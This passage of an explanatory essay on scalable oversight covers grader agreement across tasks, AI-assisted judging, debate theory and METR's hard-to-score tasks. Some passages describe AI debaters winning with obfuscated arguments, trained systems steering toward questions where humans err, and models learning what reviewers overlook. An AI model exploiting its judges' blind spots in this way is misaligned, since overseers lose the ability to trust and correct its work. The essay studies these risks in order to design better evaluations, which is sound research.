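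These results confirm that the arithmetic works if the specialists are right. If a real cardiologist wrongly ruled out heart disease, every system that had correctly diagnosed it would look wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could fit the format, for instance if engineers responsible for different parts of a product each confirm that a bug isn't in their part. It is hard to see how to do the same for an essay.

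### What kinds of work the experiments covered

| Work judged | Kind of help | Judges | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story that judges can't read in full | Conversation, consultancy, debate | People and models | Yes |
| Exam questions, including law and medicine | Conversation, opposing arguments, research questions | People | Yes |
| Claims about science and technology | Consultancy, debate | People and models | Yes, by the researchers |
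| Detective stories | Debate | People | Yes |
| Code, mathematics and logic | Critique, debate | Mostly models | Tests or known answers |
| Questions with one specialty per option | Ruling options out | Simulated specialists | Yes |

No one in these experiments graded an essay, chose between two replies to an everyday request, or decided whether a research finding was important. Each medical question came with two fixed answers, so judging them is quite different from grading a reply to a worried patient.

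AI help should work best when judges disagree because one of them has missed an error or lacks a fact that a model can supply. A critique that lists the spelling mistakes in a cover letter won't resolve a disagreement about how much spelling should count. A model can't supply facts that only the user knows, but it could point out that they are missing. Judges might then agree more often that the answer should have included a request for them. Health advice would be a good place to test this, because physicians disagreed more when facts were missing.

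### Testing help without an answer key

Suppose two people grade essays and agree 63 percent of the time. A researcher then gives both of them the same AI-written critiques, and agreement rises to 90 percent. The critiques may have shown the graders flaws they had missed, or may have persuaded them of the same opinion. Without an answer key, the researcher can't tell whether the graders became more accurate.

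Judges who rely on the same AI assistant can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two judges each answer 75 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, as checked against an answer key, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 62.5 percent of the time. If both instead copy an assistant that is also right 75 percent of the time, they agree on every question but are still wrong on a quarter of them. The formula that converts agreement into an error rate would give zero in this case.

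Judges' impressions of their own accuracy can't replace checking their answers against an answer key. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. The graders who said that AI-written lists of the problems in proofs helped them judge the proofs more accurately may have been right, but their opinion is weak evidence.

Researchers can use experts' verdicts in place of an answer key, as in sandwiching. If experts and judges err independently, the experts' errors shrink the measured gain from AI help, just as grader error shrinks the measured gap between two systems. If the experts are wrong on 18 percent of yes-or-no questions, a gain of 10 points would be measured as 6.4 points. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the experts, those errors inflate the measured gain instead. Judges who copied the assistant's answers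 would match the experts every time but still be wrong on 18 percent of the questions.

When experts judge work by different standards, whether AI help appears to improve a judge's ratings can depend on which experts the ratings are compared with. The three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health each had a different priority, so AI help that brought a judge's ratings closer to one psychiatrist's could move them further from another's.

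Some professional work allows a direct test. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), two groups of reviewers, one with an AI assistant and one without, decided whether each legal requirement was met in court cases where one side had asked to win by default. The study had reference answers for the cases and gave some cases to several reviewers, so it can measure accuracy and agreement separately. This design depends on the question being narrow, and a test of whether a lawyer had argued a case well would be much harder to design.

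*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate. It raises the question of how an overseer should respond when a system trained with a scalable oversight method seems to be misbehaving. Either the method has failed or the overseer has misjudged what the system did, and the overseer may have no independent way to find out which.

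In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are particularly concerned about AI safety research. Much of it consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers can't measure performance on these tasks directly, so they would have to predict it from performance on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues also doubt that existing forms of debate would work here, because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that use the same faulty dataset may look to a judge like ten separate confirmations.

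### What debate theory assumes about the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the training described in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), two AI systems debate a question, a person judges, and the verdict determines their rewards. If honest arguments usually win, training should make the systems more honest.

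The safety case sketch also requires "good human input", guarantees that the systems explore enough strategies during training, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is very hard to find. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dishonest debaters won with such arguments, and with ambiguous language, in early experiments with people. Researchers then proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but more recent experiments with human judges have not used it.

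*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) examines what "good human input" has to mean. The theory is based on a hypothetical investigation in which people would answer a question at every point that requires human judgment. This investigation would be too large to run in full, so two AI systems debate what its conclusion would be, and people answer only a few of the questions. Asking enough people can compensate for random errors. If everyone gets a question wrong, the conclusion has to be reached through other questions.

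Irving therefore suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, called ε (epsilon), without assuming that anyone knows which ones. In his modified debate, one system, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to a share ε of the questions with any answers he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob replaces.

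If Alice claims that a program is safe and her whole case depends on one human answer, Bob can win by replacing that answer. If she has five separate arguments, each sufficient by itself, Bob has to defeat all five without exceeding the number of answers he may replace. The rule protects against human error, but Alice will also lose some debates in which her claim is true and the human answer was correct.

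Even if people are wrong on only a small fraction ε of the questions they normally encounter, say 1 percent, AI systems trained to win debates could learn to steer toward those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that an error rate measured on ordinary questions therefore doesn't establish that a debate is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a similar point about research by AI agents, where the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

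In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would allow a rough estimate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This second approach finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but doesn't show that people's actual error rate is below it.

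UK AISI asks in its agenda whether supervision would improve if developers pooled several people's judgments, gave more weight to confident ones, or let people discuss a case first. Carro and colleagues have early results for factual claims. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence, the groups were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent before the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before it and 62 percent after. Verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of all verdicts.

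*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes in another way. A person checks a model's claim over several rounds. The theory's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates must be known for each application. If they are 20 and 10 percent, a false claim passes one round at most 30 percent of the time and three independent rounds less than 3 percent of the time. But extra rounds will not help someone who has misunderstood the check, because they will make the same mistake in every round.

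## Comparing the cases: should claims about oversight be split by task type?

Nearly all the experiments with AI-assisted judges used questions that had an answer key, but much of the work people want from AI systems has none. How far the results apply to that work depends on how much grading differs from one kind of task to another. The main cases compare as follows:

| Task | Question | Graders | Agreement | Main source of disagreement | Answer key? |
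|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | Is it correct? | Former olympiad contestants | 90% | Overlooked errors | For some final answers |
| Research mathematics | How much progress, 0 to 3? | Mathematicians | 56% | What counts as progress | For follow-up questions |
| Patches | Does it meet a shared rubric? | The study's authors, at Google | About 80% | Overlooked requirements | Tests, some of them faulty |
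| Code review comments | Known bug, other valid point, or noise? | Engineers | 48–75% | What counts as useful | For the known bug |
| Freshman essays | Which of nine grades? | 53 educated readers | Correlation 0.31 | Random error and personal taste | No |
| Literary passages | Which is better written? | Trained writers | Kappa 0.41–0.67 | Taste | No |
| Literary passages | Which is better written? | General readers | Kappa 0.08–0.12 | Taste, perhaps carelessness | No |
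| Health advice | Does it meet a criterion? | Physicians | 77.5% | Mostly unexplained, partly missing facts | No |
| Everyday requests | Which reply is better, or neither? | Graduate students | 59% | Undefined "quality", inconsistency | No |
| Professional work (GDPval) | Which is better? | Experts in the occupation | 71% | Probably priorities | No |
| Professional work (MKA) | Does it meet a specific criterion? | Experts | 99.8% | Almost none | The task author's rubric |
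| Business cases | What share of your own criteria does it meet? | Experienced case graders | 47% within ten points | Different rubrics | An instructor's solution |
| Criticisms of papers | Is it correct? | Scientists | 85–88% | Probably loose wording | No |
| Criticisms of papers | How significant is it? | Scientists | 59–60% | What counts as important | No |

Percentages based on different numbers of options can't be ranked. Kappa and similar coefficients allow a fairer comparison, though still a rough one, and every subject with several of them has both good and bad results:

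| Subject | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.19 (two raters, each with their own rubrics) | 0.84 (two raters with the same rubrics) |
| Health | 0.17 (did the reply refer the user to professional help?) | 0.77 (safety, with narrowed questions and training) |
| Fiction | 0.08 (general readers, quality) | 0.67 (trained writers, quality) |
| Professional and scientific work | 0.06 (is there enough evidence for a criticism?) | 0.996 (specific criteria) |

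Each subject's range is 0.6 to 0.9 wide, while the midpoints are within about 0.15 of one another. Extremes are a crude summary, because a subject with more results will tend to have a wider range, and the 0.06 is largely due to lopsided verdicts. Studies that kept the same graders and outputs and changed only the question are better evidence, because differences between subjects can't explain a change in agreement. The four people who read replies to users with delusions agreed well on whether the model had recognized the problem but barely agreed on whether it had referred the user to professional help.

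The first table can't show whether agreement depends on the subject or the question, because researchers tend to ask whether a proof is correct but which story is better. None of these studies asked mathematicians which of two correct proofs is more elegant, or asked critics whether a story contradicts itself about the hero's age. If critics agreed about the age and mathematicians disagreed about elegance, the subject would matter less than it seems to. The graders also differed in training, and no group graded every kind of work. Where agreement is high, the graders may all be making the same mistake.

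### Evidence from twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* allows a wider comparison, with over 70,000 human-judged items from 20 datasets. Where several people had judged the same items, the researchers measured how well a single rater matched the combined ratings. For scores on a scale, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both sets of ratings put the items in the same order.

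The correlations for four sets of conversations were 0.80, 0.79, 0.61 and 0.56, which span almost the whole range found across all materials. For translations, the correlation was 0.81 from English to German and 0.62 from Chinese to English. Graders judged a single property in the two sets of conversations with the higher correlations and four properties in the other two, so the question they were asked may again explain part of the difference.

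For categorical judgments, the human kappa ranged from 0.27 on a dataset about conversation safety to 1.0 on a dataset about which strategy a piece of reasoning uses. Agreement between two individuals would be lower than these figures.

The researchers also tested 11 AI models as judges, and human agreement was a poor guide to how well the models did. On whether a summary is factually consistent, the human kappa was 0.74 and GPT-4o's was 0.72. On reasoning strategies, the human kappa was 1.0, but GPT-4o's was only 0.42.

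Results varied with the items, even for the same question about the same kind of task. GPT-4o's kappa for judging whether answers followed instructions was 0.84 on ordinary items but 0.58 on adversarial ones. For Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, it fell from 0.72 to 0.20. These models date from 2024, so the values don't apply to current judges, but a result on ordinary items is clearly weak evidence about items chosen to mislead. The paper recommends checking an AI judge against human verdicts on each task before using it. It adds that people and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case the human verdicts need checking too.

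### What a shared rubric does to a dispute

Graders who share a rubric usually agree more, as the results for patches, business cases and MKA suggest.

Grading involves deciding what counts and then checking whether the output has it. With a shared rubric, the rubric's author makes the first decision for all the graders. They no longer disagree about what counts, but another author might have decided differently, and agreement among the graders doesn't measure that difference.

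Suppose the variance in each grader's marks is 8, of which 4 comes from the quality of the outputs, 3 from outputs that happen to suit the rubric, and 1 from mistakes in applying it. Two graders with their own rubrics have marks that correlate at 4/8, or 0.50. If they share a rubric, the correlation rises to 7/8, or 0.88, although quality still accounts for only half of the variance in each mark. Adding graders helps much less when they all use one rubric:

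| Ten graders, averaged | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|
| One shared rubric | 4 / (4 + 3 + 0.1) = 56% |
| Ten separate rubrics | 4 / (4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 91% |

Using several rubrics works this well only if the people who write them are trying to measure the same thing. The three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health were trying to measure different things, and an average of their rubrics would have matched none of their views. An organization may also have good reasons to impose one standard, as Google may when it wants uniform code. It should then say who set the standard, because people who object to a grade will have to argue with whoever wrote the rubric.

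Evaluators can measure how much grades depend on who wrote the rubric by having a second qualified person write one and regrading the same outputs. When Google's raters did something similar, they often changed their verdicts.

### How a pooled figure can hide a failure

Suppose a new oversight method raises judges' accuracy from 70 to 90 percent on 800 questions with answer keys, but leaves it at 65 percent on 200 advice tasks. Pooling all 1,000 gives:

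before: (800 × 0.70 + 200 × 0.65) / 1,000 = 69 percent

after: (800 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.65) / 1,000 = 85 percent

The method made no difference when people supervised advice, but someone who saw only the pooled rise from 69 to 85 percent would expect it to help there. Even if accuracy on advice had dropped to 55 percent, the pooled figure would have risen to 83. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of tasks. With 200 questions that have answer keys and 800 advice tasks, the same method would raise the pooled figure only from 66 to 70 percent. Researchers tend to choose questions with answer keys because they are easy to score, so a pooled figure may give little weight to the tasks people know least about.

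However, splitting the results makes each estimate less precise. With 200 advice tasks judged before and another 200 after, the margin of error on the change is about 9 percentage points, so a finding of "no change" is compatible with a useful improvement or a serious decline. With 100 tasks in each category, the margin is about 13 points, and an evaluator who looks through enough categories will find one where, by chance, the method seems to fail. That is a reason to choose a few categories in advance and collect enough tasks in each.

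### Is checking easier than doing?

A single claim about oversight might be enough if judging work is easier than producing it on every kind of task. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, describes the idea that judging is easier than producing as a common theme of scalable oversight. An AI assistant can make a person's judging easier still, and its help should in turn be easier to check because the assistant is also only evaluating. Leike expects this to hold in particular for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and often has no answer key.

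Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but checking whether it works takes very little time.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such examples are unrepresentative. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, to Christiano's apparent belief that solutions are generally easy to verify. If Christiano is right, people can delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because they will notice when it is bad. Wentworth expects that most of the goods in his own house have flaws he never noticed but would have paid to avoid.

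In computer science, checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing one. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check by definition, and many of these problems seem very hard to solve. But this doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

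A grader doesn't have to judge every possible program, however. They can accept only programs that obviously stop, and send the others back. They can also ask for evidence. For example, when someone multiplies two large prime numbers, finding the primes from the result alone may be extremely hard, but a computer can check the claim almost instantly if the primes are handed over too. A grader who demands such evidence will reject some good work that lacks it, but this may be acceptable.

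The two sides are also partly talking about different checks: confirming a reported flaw and confirming that no flaws remain. A grader can confirm in seconds that a program crashes on an empty list. To confirm that the program has no faults, the grader has to rule out every input that could cause one, and a dishonest author needs to hide only one. Peer review is manageable partly because nobody expects a reviewer to find everything, and a second reviewer raises only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms. So Leike's argument works better for confirming a flaw that an assistant has found than for certifying that none remain. For essays, even confirming a flaw may not settle the grade, because two readers can agree that an ending is sentimental but disagree about whether that makes it worse.

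In Leike's own experiment, people judged whether code written by a model was correct, without running it. Those who read critiques by another model did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a small model could check. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate with this training, but less accurate when OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer. How easy an output is to check therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model that wrote it, as well as on the type of task.

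### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Even if people can't check some kinds of work, a model trained on work they can check might do the rest well. Leike describes an experiment on this, in which OpenAI trained a larger model on a small model's labels, including the mistakes. The larger model became noticeably more accurate than the small one on a range of standard language tasks, but barely more accurate at predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike remarked that the language-task results alone would have led people to expect much better. He considers this some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working as models surpass their graders, though he cautions that people differ from small models.

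A more recent experiment found that skill carries over more easily from chat requests to mathematics and coding than in the other direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models with either an automatic verifier that rewarded correct answers or a reward model that scored responses for quality. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Gains on open-ended requests required a reward model and grew as the training requests became more open-ended, while gains from the verifier leveled off however open-ended the requests were.

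This suggests that developers can't rely on automatically checked training to improve open-ended work. But the models wrote single short responses without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to agents that work for hours. The study also had no human participants, so AI judges measured the open-ended gains. A reward model and an AI judge may give high scores to the same kinds of responses, which would make the comparison overstate the benefit of training with a reward model.

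Benchmark scores on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, explains that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train models. Developers train models extensively on such tasks, so an evaluator who wants gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance has to make them more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard.

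The overestimate could be large. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam using data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. Differences in how checkable the tasks are don't explain the whole gap, because real tasks also tend to require more knowledge of a particular company and its code.

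All this evidence is about what models can do, so it doesn't show what judges can detect, which is what a claim about oversight needs. If models' skill carries over to open-ended work and people's ability to grade it doesn't, models will get better at work that people can't assess. Researchers could test directly whether grading ability carries over by measuring how much a method helps judges on law and code, predicting the gain on physics, and only then looking at the physics answer key. The early signs are not encouraging, since an AI judge's agreement with physicians on one clinical task was a poor predictor of its agreement on another.

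### Dividing tasks by what would settle a dispute

Splitting claims by subject can still combine cases that have little in common. Pathologists nearly always matched the expert diagnosis for invasive cancer but only about half the time for atypia, so a single claim about "medicine", or even "breast biopsies", would be badly wrong about one of the two diagnoses. In HealthBench, a case's specialty hardly predicted whether physicians would disagree. These results favor a third view, that subject matters less than whether anything outside a grader's opinion can settle the question, which criterion the grader applies, and how close the output is to the borderline.

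However, nobody knows how close an output is to the borderline until people have graded it, so an evaluator can't easily pick out the clear cases in advance. A statistical model given the HealthBench cases could barely predict which ones would divide physicians. An evaluator can instead create cases of known difficulty. Leike suggests deliberately adding a flaw to a response, which yields a pair in which one version is almost certainly worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. For health advice, this could mean deleting a warning about alcohol from a reply about a medicine. Leike cautions that natural-looking flaws are hard to make.

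Criteria have a different weakness, which is that evaluators choose them. A company that sells an AI legal assistant could test only whether the cases cited in its memos exist. Graders would answer that question very accurately, but clients also want to know whether the advice is sound.

A more useful division may be by what would settle a disagreement between two graders, since this also determines what a study can measure:

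| What would settle it | Example | What a study can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Running a checker or test | Does the program crash on an empty list? | Accuracy, after an audit of the test |
| Looking again at a disputed point | Is the third step of this proof valid? | Accuracy against experts' verdicts after discussion, and detection of planted errors |
| Asking the user | Is this medicine safe for someone who hasn't mentioned their age? | Whether judges notice the missing fact, and their accuracy once they have it |
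| Choosing a standard | Is this cover letter too informal? | Agreement under each standard, reported separately |

One piece of work can raise all four kinds of question. For example, a research report may contain a program that crashes, misstate a source, fail to account for a budget the client never mentioned, and have a tone that some readers dislike. So evaluators should split their claims by kind of question more than by type of task. The subject is still worth stating because it determines which experts are qualified to judge and which tasks the evaluator has sampled.

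### Writing out a limited claim

Here is an invented example of a claim that stays within its evidence:

Software engineers had 20 minutes to judge whether each patch by model B fixed the reported bug. With critiques by model A, they were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for engineers without help and 78 percent for engineers who saw only model A's verdict. Engineers with critiques accepted 14 percent of faulty patches and rejected 16 percent of working ones, compared with 30 and 22 percent for engineers without help. Each group judged the same 400 patches to Python projects, half of them faulty. Two other engineers had identified the faulty patches by running extra tests, and had disagreed on 6 percent of the patches before discussing them. Nobody had trained model B to win these engineers' approval or deliberately hidden flaws in the patches, and the engineers did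 not judge whether the patches were easy to maintain.

The comparison includes a group that saw only model A's verdict because judges can improve just by copying a good model. Readers can use the two error rates to work out what to expect when faulty patches are rarer than in the test. If 5 percent of patches are faulty and the error rates stay the same, about 0.9 percent of the patches that engineers accept with critiques will be faulty, compared with 2.0 percent without help. These figures can't be calculated from the overall accuracy of 85 percent alone. The sentence about training matters because a model that has learned what these engineers overlook could make them much less accurate.

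Replies to worried patients may have no comparable accuracy figure. A developer could still report how often judges notice a deleted warning, how often they notice that the patient's age is missing, and how much ratings differ between groups of clinicians. A developer who expects the method that worked on patches to work on these replies too should label that as a prediction and give the evidence for it.

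### METR's hard-to-score tasks

This problem has some urgency because AI models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal notes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

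METR also tested work that depends on judgment. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they are not ready to replace human graders on such questions.

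Models have improved on the judgment tasks. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". But METR has few tasks of this kind, so it can't say how fast models are improving on them. METR's Matt Putz described such tasks as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

If METR had averaged these tasks with its much larger set of software tasks, the result would have looked like rapid progress on everything. Reporting them separately avoids this, but the scores are still only as reliable as the staff's judgment. Graders tend to disagree most about borderline work, so the rise to "borderline above the bar" could partly reflect which researcher scored the design. Having two researchers score each design independently would show how much the scores depend on the grader.
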